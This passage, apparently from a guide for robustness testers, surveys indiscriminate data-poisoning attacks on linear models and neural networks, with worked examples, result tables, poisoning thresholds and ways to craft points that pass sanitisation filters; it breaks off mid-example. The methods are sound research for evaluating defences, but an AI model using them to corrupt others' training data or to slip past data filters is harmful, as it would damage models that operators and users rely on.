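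Biggio and colleagues ran this kind of search on support vector machines (SVMs) that tell two handwritten digits apart: 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each run had 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. They took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and changed its pixels in small steps of fixed length, updating the SVM after each step. The steps had to be small because their gradient formula holds only while the same training points remain support vectors. These are the points on or inside the margin, and they alone determine the SVM. If the poisoned image stops being a support vector, small changes to it no longer affect the model and the search halts. This can happen when the starting image already looks too much like the digit it is labeled as.

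One such image, equal to 1% of the clean data, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a plain label flip, so it also shows how much the optimisation added. In the first problem, the foot of the 7 straightened until the image began to resemble a 1. These were example runs. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many runs, the error grew steadily with the number of points but varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small datasets.

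Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the reverse-mode attack with perfect knowledge on the same spam and ransomware data as in their transfer experiments. They again used 100 training examples and averaged the results over ten random splits. The spam dataset, Spambase, describes 4,601 emails by the presence or absence of 54 words. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error on Spambase rose to as much as 30% for logistic regression and Adaline (a linear classifier trained with squared error). Both models gave similar results on the ransomware data.

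Both groups trained on very small datasets, partly because each step of the attack needs another round of training. Their percentages may not hold for a model trained on a hundred times as much data.

### Choosing the bad parameters first

An attacker can avoid retraining inside the search by working backwards. The attacker first picks target parameters $\theta^*$ that perform badly, then looks for poisoned points that would make training stop there. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the poisoned points have to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

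$$g(\mathcal{D}_c) + \epsilon\, g(\mathcal{D}_p) = 0,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient of the loss at $\theta^*$ and $\epsilon$ is the poisoning fraction relative to the clean data. (Any penalty adds its own gradient, which the poisoned points must cancel too.) Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, search for such points by minimising the squared length of the left-hand side. They build on an earlier method by Koh and colleagues, the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum. Because $\theta^*$ is fixed, the search never has to retrain the model.

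Suppose the attacker in the three-point example wants $w = 0$. The clean gradient there is $\sum(wx-y)x = -14$, and each copy of $(3,-3)$ adds $9$, so cancelling the gradient takes $14/9 \approx 1.56$ copies. Two copies are therefore enough, though they overshoot to $w = -0.125$, where the loss is 8.86, compared with 7 at $w = 0$. Replacing the second copy with $(3,-5/3)$ would give exactly $w = 0$. One point isn't enough if $x$ and $y$ must lie between $-3$ and $3$, because no valid point adds more than 9.

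Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, turned this kind of counting argument into a general lower bound. If the training objective has no penalty and $\theta$ is any other model, the number of poisoned points needed to reach $\theta^*$ is at least

$$\frac{\sum_{\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\ell(\theta^*;x,y) - \ell(\theta;x,y)\big]}{\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y) - \ell(\theta^*;x,y)\big]}.$$

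The numerator is the advantage $\theta$ has over the target on the clean data, and the denominator is the most one poisoned point can reduce that advantage. With fewer poisoned points than this ratio, $\theta$ would still have an advantage, so training would not return the target. Comparing the target $w = 0$ with the clean model $w = 1$ gives $7/13.5 \approx 0.52$. As the comparison model approaches $w = 0$, the bound rises to $14/9$, the same number as before.

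Their attack builds the poisoned set one point at a time. It trains on the data so far, finds the valid point on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most, adds that point and repeats. In the example, it picks $(3,-3)$ twice, overshoots, then picks $(3,3)$ to come back, and the swings around $w = 0$ get smaller. Suya and colleagues prove that for convex losses with suitable regularisation, the largest difference in loss between the trained model and the target shrinks to zero at a rate of about $(\log m)/m$, where $m$ is the number of points added. The proof requires that some training set could produce the target and that the attacker finds the best point at each step.

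The attack was tested on SVMs with two datasets. MNIST 1–7 has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. A pretrained network had converted each photograph into 2,048 features. The attack stopped when the model was close enough to the target. Errors are in per cent.

| Dataset | Intended error | Points added | Relative to clean data | Lower bound on points | Error reached |
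|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 5 | 1,737 | 13% | 874 | 5.4 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 10 | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 9.8 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 15 | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 | 14.1 |
| Dogfish | 10 | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 10.2 |
| Dogfish | 20 | 89 | 4.9% | 45 | 18.0 |
| Dogfish | 30 | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 28.3 |

The lower bound is between 47% and 79% of the number of points used, so in any row a better attack could use at most 53% fewer points to produce the same model. A different model with the same error might take far fewer points to reach, but the proof of convergence does not help find one. Suya and colleagues took their targets from a heuristic by Koh and colleagues that favours bad models with a low loss on the clean data.

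### When target parameters are out of reach

Lu and colleagues show that the parameters an attacker can reach depend heavily on the loss function. With least squares and no limits on the poisoned points, an attacker can reach any target at any poisoning fraction above zero. In the example, the single point $(3, -14/3)$ gives $w = 0$. With a thousand copies of the clean data, $(3, -4667)$ would do the same.

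Logistic regression is different. At a target $\theta^*$, a poisoned point's contribution to the gradient along $\theta^*$ depends only on its margin $t = y\,\theta^{*\top}x$ and equals $-t/(1+e^t)$, which never falls below about $-0.28$. A point that the target model classifies with more confidence soon contributes less, because its loss is already close to zero. The attacker therefore can't make up for a small number of points by making them extreme. For two classes this gives a poisoning threshold, a fraction of the clean data below which the target is out of reach:

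$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\theta^{*\top} g(\mathcal{D}_c)}{0.28},\; 0\right\}.$$

In a one-feature classifier whose clean points all have $yx = 1$, any negative weight misclassifies every clean point. For a target weight of $-1$, the formula gives $\tau \approx 2.6$, so the attacker needs about 2.6 times as much poisoned data as clean data. For a target of $-0.1$, the threshold is only about 0.19. A tester who tried only $-1$ would therefore conclude that the classifier was far safer than it is.

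An attacker can also do damage without reaching the target parameters. On ten-class MNIST, Lu and colleagues started with logistic regression at 92.4% accuracy and chose target parameters that lowered it by 71 percentage points. They prove a necessary condition for ten classes, which implies that producing these parameters requires poisoned points amounting to at least roughly 29% of the clean data. Yet poisoned points amounting to only 10% of the clean data lowered accuracy by 64 points, about 90% of the drop the target parameters would cause.

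### Which datasets resist poisoning

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the strongest attacks on the same linear models, with no defence and with poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks included the KKT attack and the point-by-point attack from 2020. On most datasets, all four did about equally well. The table gives the best result for SVMs, with errors in per cent and increases in percentage points. Adult contains census records labelled by income, and Enron contains emails for spam detection.

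| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from projecting everything onto the clean model's weight vector. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and size is the length of the interval that valid poisoned points can cover.

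The reasoning behind these measures starts from a case that Suya and colleagues solve exactly: two equally common classes, each normally distributed on a line, and a classifier that can only choose its threshold and which side to call positive. The optimal attack puts all its points at the two ends of the permitted interval, each with the wrong label. If the budget is large enough to make the classifier swap sides, an error of 2.3% becomes 97.7%. Otherwise, the attack only moves the threshold. A shift of one standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0% when the class averages are four standard deviations apart, and from 15.9% to 26.1% when they are two apart. The same shift thus adds less error when the classes are well separated, and such classes are also harder to swap. A wider interval helps the attacker because points further out have a larger hinge loss.

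For real datasets the evidence is a correlation, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. In the table, separation divided by size matches the damage better than separation divided by spread, because it correctly puts Dogfish below MNIST 4–9, while separation divided by spread reverses them. Neither ratio orders the three most resistant datasets correctly, but those differ by less than one percentage point.

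Clean error is a poor guide to how vulnerable a dataset is to poisoning. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary cut the clean error to 0.2% but left the dataset just as vulnerable, while the error on Adult, already above 20% without poisoning, hardly rose under attack. Testers can use the two ratios as a first check on a dataset before running any attack, since they take little compute, but a high value doesn't guarantee robustness.

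### When a low figure comes from a weak attack

If four attacks fail to do much damage on a dataset, that is better evidence of safety than one failing, but a stronger attack might still succeed. Logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits once looked fairly safe, because the attack from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points with poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data. With the same amount of poisoned data, Lu and colleagues' gradient cancelling attack lowered it by about 23 points. Part of that gap comes from a looser constraint, which allowed some of the poisoned images to have pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, still about four times the 2.8-point drop.

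An optimiser can also work well on one model and fail on another. In 2020, Suya and colleagues found that the KKT attack matched their own on SVMs. On logistic regression with Dogfish, using 181 poisoned points, the KKT attack left accuracy at 99.5%, while theirs reduced it to 72.5%. They explain that the logistic loss makes the KKT attack's search problem highly non-convex. Someone who had only the KKT attack would have reported that 10% poisoning did no harm.

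Fixed labels can hide damage in the same way. In the three-point example, if the attacker keeps $y_p = 3$ and optimises $x_p$ between 0 and 3, the highest loss is 0.14, about thirty times less than $(3,-3)$ causes. Biggio, Muñoz-González and Lu and their colleagues all hold the labels fixed during the search. Starting from flipped labels avoids the worst of this, but with ten classes there are nine wrong labels to choose from, and a random choice may not be the most harmful. (If trusted people assign the labels in the real pipeline, the error runs the other way, and an attack with free labels overstates the risk.)

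Even a good optimiser gives a misleading estimate of worst-case damage if it maximises the wrong objective. *Data Poisoning for Linear Models* (Narang, Sinha and colleagues) avoids local search for ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty, by solving a convex problem that bounds the attacker's optimum from above. But the attacker in the paper, who can perturb every training point slightly, maximises the training loss. On synthetic data, the attack greatly harmed predictions on the original points when the permitted perturbation was small, but did much less harm once it reached about 1. An attacker allowed larger perturbations can still use the smaller ones, so the worst-case damage can't have fallen.

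The same logic gives a general check on attacks. Suya and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that, for undefended models under mild conditions, the damage from an optimal attack never falls as the budget grows. An attacker with points to spare can always add more of the same poison together with ordinary-looking data, in proportions that leave the trained model unchanged. In the 2020 results, the KKT attack fails this check on one of the MNIST 1–7 targets for SVMs. Test accuracy was 96.3% with about 2,500 poisoned points and 98.3% with about 5,000, a difference too large to be explained by the limited size of the test set (2,163 images). The point-by-point attack also fails in the three-point example, where its third point, $(3,3)$, brings the model back towards the target and lowers the loss from 8.86 to 5.40. Passing the check is little evidence that an attack is optimal, because a weak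 attack can also do steadily more damage as its budget grows.

Several other checks are cheap on a linear model:

- Verify the hypergradient by moving one point slightly and retraining. In the example, going from $x_p = 3$ to $3.01$ raises the loss by 0.0205, which matches the slope of 2.05.
- Increase the number of training steps $K$ in reverse-mode differentiation. If the damage keeps growing, the earlier value was too small.
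- Start from many different points and labels, and report the worst result instead of the average. A wide spread means that more starts would probably find something worse.
- Run both a hypergradient attack and a target-parameter attack with several targets. They fail for different reasons, so a large disagreement shows that at least one of them is weak.
- Try the attack on a dataset with a known weakness. An implementation that can't raise the error of an undefended SVM on Enron by something like 30 points at 3% poisoning isn't ready to vouch for anything else.

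The final measurement should use the full training set even if the search ran on a sample. Biggio and colleagues added one poisoned image to 100 training images and got errors of 15–20% on pairs of digits, including 7 and 1. When a model was trained on all 13,007 images of 7 and 1, plus poisoned data equal to 3% of them, the best of four attacks reached an error of 3.6%. The feasible sets and regularisation also differed, so sample size may not explain the whole gap, but a model trained on 100 examples is a poor substitute for one trained on thousands.

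## Testing the training step on neural networks

A linear model has to change its predictions everywhere to accommodate one poisoned point, while a neural network can fit the point by changing its predictions only near it. For example, adding $(2.5,-3)$ to the earlier clean points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ lowers the slope of the fitted line through the origin from 1 to 0.32 and raises half the squared error on the clean points from 0 to 3.2. A flexible curve can pass through all four points, so only inputs close to 2.5 get a bad prediction.

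Label flipping is almost useless as a test of a neural network, although Khan and Abusager describe it as the usual way to study indiscriminate damage. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu added images with flipped labels equal to 3% of the clean MNIST training data. Logistic regression lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, a three-layer network lost 0.05, and a small convolutional network (CNN) lost 0.01.

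Both networks lost at most 0.1 points even with as many flipped images as clean ones. This is hard to explain if the experiment used the same rule as the smaller attack, which replaces each label $y$ with $10-y$. Half of the 3s would then be labeled 7 and half of the 7s labeled 3, and the data would not show which label was right. The result makes sense if the wrong labels varied from copy to copy, because the right label would still be the most common. A tester with a large budget should therefore flip labels by a consistent rule.

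The hypergradient is also less reliable for networks because their training loss isn't convex. Training can end at many different points, including some where the loss is so flat that the Hessian has no inverse. The endpoint depends partly on the random initial weights, so a hypergradient computed for one training run may not apply to the next.

Muñoz-González and colleagues built an attack on reverse-mode differentiation, which avoids the inverse, but their attack optimises poisoned points one at a time. In 2017 it worked well with 1,000 MNIST training images. When Lu, Kamath and Yu ran it on the full dataset at 3% poisoning, it took 239 hours to lower the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.37 points. It took 2,153 hours, about three months, to lower the CNN's accuracy by 0.09 points.

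### Generating the poisoned points with a second network

Lu, Kamath and Yu treat the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker leads and the defender follows. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) searches for a solution by alternating between the two players. The defender takes ordinary gradient steps on the model's parameters $\theta$. After every 20 of these steps by default, the attacker takes a step along the total gradient, without waiting for training to finish. The total gradient has the same formula as the hypergradient, and conjugate gradients again replace the matrix inverse.

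The attacker also doesn't adjust poisoned images individually. A generator network with weights $\phi$ takes clean images and their labels and outputs altered images. The attacker changes only $\phi$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\,\frac{dL}{d\phi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta J,$$

where $L$ is the validation loss, $J$ is the training objective, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The same weights produce every poisoned image, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of images. Before the game starts, the generator learns to reproduce its input, which keeps the altered images close to real ones. They also keep their correct labels. To measure the damage, the tester discards the model from the game and trains a new one from scratch on the clean and generated images.

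The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the amount of poisoned data is 3% of the amount of clean data. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Label flips | Best earlier optimised attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
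| MNIST, CNN | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 69.44 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison makes TGDA look somewhat better than it is, because the earlier attack there is MetaPoison, which was designed for targeted poisoning. On MNIST the improvement is clear, and TGDA took 75 hours on the CNN, compared with 2,153 for the earlier attack.

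Whether networks look more robust than linear models depends partly on the measure. Logistic regression lost more percentage points of accuracy than the MNIST networks, but its error rate rose by only about a third, from 7.7% to 10.4%. The CNN's error rate more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, and ResNet-18's also more than doubled. The networks' small drops in accuracy are therefore not reassuring for an operator who cares about the number of mistakes.

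These figures also understate the damage an attacker can do. Taking 20 attacker steps for every training step raised the three-layer network's loss from 1.50 to 1.71 points, with about ten times as much computation. Two parts of the method were essential. The same network lost only 0.02 points when the model didn't retrain during the game, and 0.57 when the generator skipped its initial training. The attack's images also keep their correct labels, so an attacker who controls the labels as well might do more damage.

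### Choosing bad weights and cancelling their gradient

To estimate how much more damage was possible than TGDA achieved, Lu and colleagues overwrote a network's weights directly, a method called parameter corruption. At 3% poisoning, TGDA changed the CNN's weights by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Parameter corruption changed the weights by 50% and lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. So the network is easy to damage if the attacker can choose the direction of the change, and the hard part is finding data that push training in that direction.

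Gradient cancelling then proceeds as it does for a linear model, using the corrupted weights as target parameters and starting from randomly chosen clean images.

With a network, however, a zero gradient at the target doesn't guarantee that training will stop there. For example, a two-layer network that predicts $uvx$, trained on the single point $(1,1)$ with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, has gradients $(uv-1)v$ and $(uv-1)u$. Both are zero at $u=v=0$, even without poisoned data. But training that starts at $u=v=0.1$ moves away from zero and ends at $uv=1$, the correct answer. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained every network from scratch and reported the accuracy it reached.

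### Deriving the poisoning threshold

The poisoning threshold for a network comes from its last layer. Let $z$ be the features that the earlier layers compute, $W$ the weights of the last layer, and $s = W^\top z$ the scores for the $c$ classes. The network turns these scores into probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the labeled class and 0 elsewhere. With cross-entropy loss, the extension of logistic loss to several classes, the gradient with respect to the scores is $p-y$.

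At the target, the average gradient for $W$ has to be zero. Multiplying each entry of this gradient by the matching weight and adding up the results gives one number per example:

$$q = s^\top(p-y).$$

If $\bar q_c$ and $\bar q_p$ are the averages of $q$ over the clean and poisoned data, and $\epsilon$ is the poisoning fraction relative to the clean data, the target requires

$$\bar q_c + \epsilon\,\bar q_p = 0.$$

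Bad parameters usually have a positive $\bar q_c$, so the poisoned points have to supply a negative $\bar q_p$. They can only do so to a limited extent. The lowest values of $q$ occur when the labeled class leads all the others by the same margin $t$, which gives

$$q = -\frac{(c-1)\,t}{e^t + c - 1}.$$

For two classes, this never falls below $-0.28$, as in logistic regression. For ten classes, the minimum is about $-1.10$, at $t \approx 2.1$, so the attacker needs $\epsilon \geq \bar q_c/1.10$ whatever images they choose. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't account for the earlier layers or where training starts.

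Lu and colleagues used 0.28 to calculate the thresholds they report, even for datasets with many classes, because these thresholds predicted their results better. The proved bound is about a quarter of the reported threshold for ten classes, and about an eleventh for TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small training photographs. The table gives both the bound and the threshold. Fractions are relative to the clean data, and accuracy losses are in percentage points. The "target" column shows the loss from overwriting the weights directly.

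| Dataset and network | Target | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | At reported threshold | Reported threshold | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 248% | 63% |
| MNIST, CNN | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 98% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 129% | 33% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 108% | 10% |

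At 3% poisoning, gradient cancelling did between 2.5 and 9 times as much damage as TGDA on these four networks. As with logistic regression, part of the advantage on MNIST comes from out-of-range pixel values. With clipping, the accuracy loss at 3% fell from 6.1 to 3.3 points for the three-layer network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the CNN. Both are still well above TGDA's 1.5 and 1.1.

### What the phase transition means for accuracy

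Lu and colleagues describe the threshold as a phase transition, meaning that a target changes from unreachable to reachable as the poisoning fraction crosses it. Accuracy followed the same pattern on a small artificial dataset with two features and two classes, where the targets misclassified every point. Gradient cancelling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the fraction was above the threshold.

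The networks show no such jump. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, far below any reported threshold, ResNet-18 had lost 63% of what it would lose at the target parameters, and the CNN had lost 39%. At 10%, the CNN had lost 81%. As with logistic regression, an attacker can do much of the damage without reaching the target parameters, so a poisoning fraction below the threshold is no evidence of safety.

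As with linear classifiers, shrinking the target weights lowers the threshold without changing the target's predictions. Halving the CNN's target weights lowered its reported threshold from 98% to 42% and raised the loss at 3% poisoning from 9.6 to 12.0 points. For logistic regression, the loss at 3% almost doubled, from 23.0 to 44.1 points.

### Pre-trained extractors and quantised networks

Many practitioners now train only a linear layer on top of a fixed feature extractor that someone else has trained on a large body of unlabeled data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) examines whether an attacker can still do damage when the extractor is trustworthy.

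Training is convex again in this setting because the features $z$ are fixed. With two classes, the threshold argument for linear models applies directly. The attacker faces a new difficulty, since they may know which feature vector would do the most harm but have no image that produces it. One approach optimises the image through the extractor, and another finds harmful features, then searches for images that match them.

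In *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Lu (2025) reports that such models are more vulnerable when the domain changes drastically, and gives the adaptation of large models to medical data as an example. A plausible reason is that an extractor trained on everyday photographs separates medical classes less clearly, and poorly separated classes were the easiest to poison in the experiments on linear models. A tester should run the attack on the features of the actual task, because a good result on the extractor's original domain may not carry over.

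Quantised networks, which store each weight with only a few bits, also need a test after quantisation. Rounding may erase a small change to a weight or enlarge it, so attacking only the full-precision model can't show how robust the quantised one is. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) cites a study of the robustness of quantised networks against poisoning.

### Unlearnable examples

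Some attacks change nearly every training example by a small amount. Researchers call the results unlearnable examples, and mostly study them as a way for people to stop others from training on their data. In 2021 Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising noise, which chooses a small perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image by solving

$$\min_\theta \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\| \leq r.$$

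The attacker's noise makes the training loss smaller by giving the network a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label and is easier to learn than the real content of the image.

Suppose the training data contains a real feature that matches the label in 90% of examples and an added feature that matches it in all of them. A rule that uses only the added feature makes no training errors, so a network gains little from learning the real one. On clean test data, where the added feature is absent, the rule does no better than chance. If a fifth of the training data is left clean, the rule also does no better than chance on those examples. The network can then reduce its loss by learning the real feature as well, and that feature still predicts the label at test time.

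*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports the same pattern in experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The percentages here are shares of the total.

| Share of training data perturbed | Test accuracy with error-minimising noise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

Most of the damage comes from perturbing the last fifth of the training data, and an attacker who adds data to a clean training set can never make the poisoned share 100%. The drop of 75 points at 100% therefore can't be compared with TGDA's 5.5 points at 3%. When Lu, Kamath and Yu enlarged the clean training set by 3% with images containing error-minimising noise, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points, about the same as with label flips. Much of the loss at 80% may come from having less useful data, so a fair control would be a network trained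 on the clean fifth alone.

Adversarial training is a natural defence. It trains the network on the most harmful small perturbation of each image, which makes a faint added pattern a less reliable clue to the image's label. In 2021, Fu and colleagues optimised noise to survive adversarial training and found that it did. The accuracy the defence recovers therefore depends on whether the attacker planned for it. Critics who take the data owner's side also say that unlearnable examples give people "a false sense of security".

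Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, did little against attacks with a small poisoning fraction. MaxUp, a version that trains on the worst of several random alterations, left TGDA's damage to the CNN unchanged at 1.11 points and reduced gradient cancelling's damage from 9.55 to 9.39 points. Neither attack relies on a shortcut across the whole training set, so a tester can't infer from these results how well augmentation works against unlearnable examples.

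### When one supplier provides a whole task

An attacker could more realistically control an entire training set when a network learns in stages, which researchers call continual learning. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn one task after another without keeping old examples. Their attacker controls the data for one task and has no access to the model or to other tasks.

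One experiment split CIFAR-10 into five tasks with two classes each. In the third task, every image of one class was given a standard corruption, such as blur, so the network could tell the two classes apart by the corruption alone. Final accuracy across all tasks fell from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 62.3% to 43.8%, and on later ones from 63.9% to 50.2%. Corrupting both classes in the same way affected twice as many images but lowered overall accuracy only to 57.8%, which suggests that most of the harm came from the network relying on the corruption to tell the classes apart.

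When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all the tasks at once, the same corruption lowered overall accuracy from 93.1% to 83.8% but did not harm the eight classes outside the poisoned task. The corruption harms other classes when a network learns in stages because the network then has no clean examples of earlier classes to correct it.

Like unlearnable examples, the attack is weaker when some of the images are left clean. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, corrupting 80% of the images in the affected classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them. Networks that store some old examples are also less vulnerable. The damage depends on the learning method too. With a second method, accuracy fell only from 18.2% to 14.8%, although it had little room to fall.

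Pawlak and colleagues also found that validation accuracy on the poisoned task looked reasonable, because the validation images came from the same corrupted source. A tester needs clean test data for every task, including tasks the attacker did not poison.

### Finding out why an attack failed

If an attack barely lowers a network's accuracy, the optimiser may have failed, the target may have been unreachable, or the model may be robust. Reachability is the easiest to check, because comparing the poisoning fraction with the threshold requires no training. If the fraction is below the proved bound, no attack can produce that target exactly, and the tester should try smaller weights or a different target. With more than two classes, the reported thresholds are only a guide.

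If the fraction is above the bound, the tester can check how much of the gradient remains at the target after the search. Lu and colleagues kept only targets for which the search loss, half the squared length of this gradient, fell below a tenth of its starting value near the threshold. A large remainder alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but changing the optimiser's settings helps. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression with three training points and a threshold of 67%. With poisoned data equal to 52% of the clean data, the search failed at every learning rate they tried. When they divided the target weights by 1.1, the threshold fell to 51% and the search succeeded at once, which showed that the failure was due to the original target rather than the optimiser.

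One can test the optimiser itself on a problem known to have a solution. One of Lu and colleagues' experiments does this incidentally. TGDA had lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 9.0 points, using as much poisoned data as clean data. They used the resulting parameters as the target for gradient cancelling, which lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points with the same budget. If TGDA's model had finished training, poisoned data that produce the target within this budget must exist, so gradient cancelling failed to find them. The reported threshold for this target was 233%, but TGDA reached it with 100%, which also shows that the threshold isn't a strict limit for ten classes.

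Sometimes the gradient does cancel but the retrained network is still accurate. The tester can then start training at the target parameters instead of random ones. If the weights stay there, the target is a stopping point that ordinary training missed, and other random starts may reach it. If they drift away, the target is unstable, like $u=v=0$ in the two-layer example.

The choice of target weights is equally suspect. When Lu and colleagues limited changes to 10% of the weights' size, random changes lowered the CNN's accuracy by 27.1 points, while the gradient-based method lowered it by only 0.4. Reaching the random weights might take more poisoned data, but the gradient-based search clearly missed more damaging targets within the same limit.

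A low figure starts to suggest robustness only when the optimiser passes these checks and several kinds of attack and target still do little damage. Even then, the figure can be far too low. For the CNN on MNIST at 3% poisoning, the largest known loss rose from 0.09 points with the 2017 attack to 1.11 with TGDA in 2022 and 12.03 with gradient cancelling and halved target weights in 2023.

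## Testing a pipeline that filters its data first

In the tests so far, the model trained on every poisoned point. A pipeline with data sanitisation removes some points before training, so the tester has to find poisoned points that do damage and also pass the filter. Attacks that ignore the filter often fail because the most damaging points tend to lie far from the clean data.

### What a filter computes

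A typical filter has a score, a removal rate and a threshold. The score $s_\beta(x,y)$ measures how unusual a point is, where $\beta$ stands for whatever the defender computes from the data first, such as the average of each class. The removal rate is the share of each class to discard. It determines the threshold $\tau_y$ for class $y$, and the filter keeps the points in

$$\mathcal{F}_\beta = \{(x,y) : s_\beta(x,y) < \tau_y\}.$$

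Koh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class and let the attacker add poisoned data equal to at most 3% of the clean data. On Enron, the attacker adds 124 emails to 4,137 clean ones, and the filter discards about 213. The filter could therefore remove every poisoned email, but if all 124 survive, every email it discards is clean.

They tested five scores. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the centres (averages) of the two classes in the combined data.

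- Distance to the class centre: $\|x-\mu_y\|_2$.
- Distance along the line between the centres: $|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)|$. This ignores every direction except the one that separates the class averages.
- Training loss: $\ell(\theta_{\mathcal{D}};x,y)$, where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is a model trained on all the data without a filter. (Some defences for regression also discard the points with the largest errors.)
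- Distance outside a low-rank subspace: $\|(I-VV^\top)x\|_2$. The columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions that account for most of the data's sum of squares, and $k$ is just large enough to leave out 5% of it.
- Distance to the fifth nearest neighbour in the combined data.

A small example shows how much the scores differ. Suppose ten clean examples labeled $+1$ sit at each of $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and ten labeled $-1$ sit at each mirror image, such as $(-1,0)$. The weights $\theta=(1,0)$ classify all 80 with zero hinge loss. The table lists each filter's scores for two suspicious points, both labeled $+1$. Each filter is fitted to the clean data, and the subspace keeps one direction.

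| Score | Highest clean score | $(2,3)$ | $(-1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance along the line | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Training loss | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance outside subspace | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Fifth nearest neighbour | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The point $(-1,0)$ is a clean example copied with the wrong label. The subspace and nearest-neighbour formulas don't use the label, so the copy gets the same score as the original. The point $(2,3)$ is far from all the clean data but passes the filters based on the line and the loss.

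### Filters that accept tight clusters

A few identical points strongly affect three of the five filters. Six copies of a point in an empty region are enough to affect the nearest-neighbour filter, as in the earlier example. The effect on the other two is less obvious.

A subspace filter has to keep any direction that accounts for more than 5% of the sum of squares. Suppose 1,000 clean points each have squared length 100, for a total of 100,000. The attacker adds 30 points of squared length 400, all in one new direction. They contribute 12,000 of the new total of 112,000, or 10.7%, so the subspace includes their direction and their score falls to zero. A single such point would contribute only 0.4%, and the filter would probably remove it.

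For the loss filter, a larger cluster gives the model more reason to fit it. Take an SVM with penalty weight $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1,000 training points. Suppose $m$ poisoned points labeled $+1$ get a score of $-1$ from the existing features, and also have the value 1 on a feature that no clean point uses. If the other weights stay fixed, training chooses the new feature's weight $w$ by minimising

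$$\frac{0.01}{2}w^2 + \frac{m}{1000}(2-w),$$

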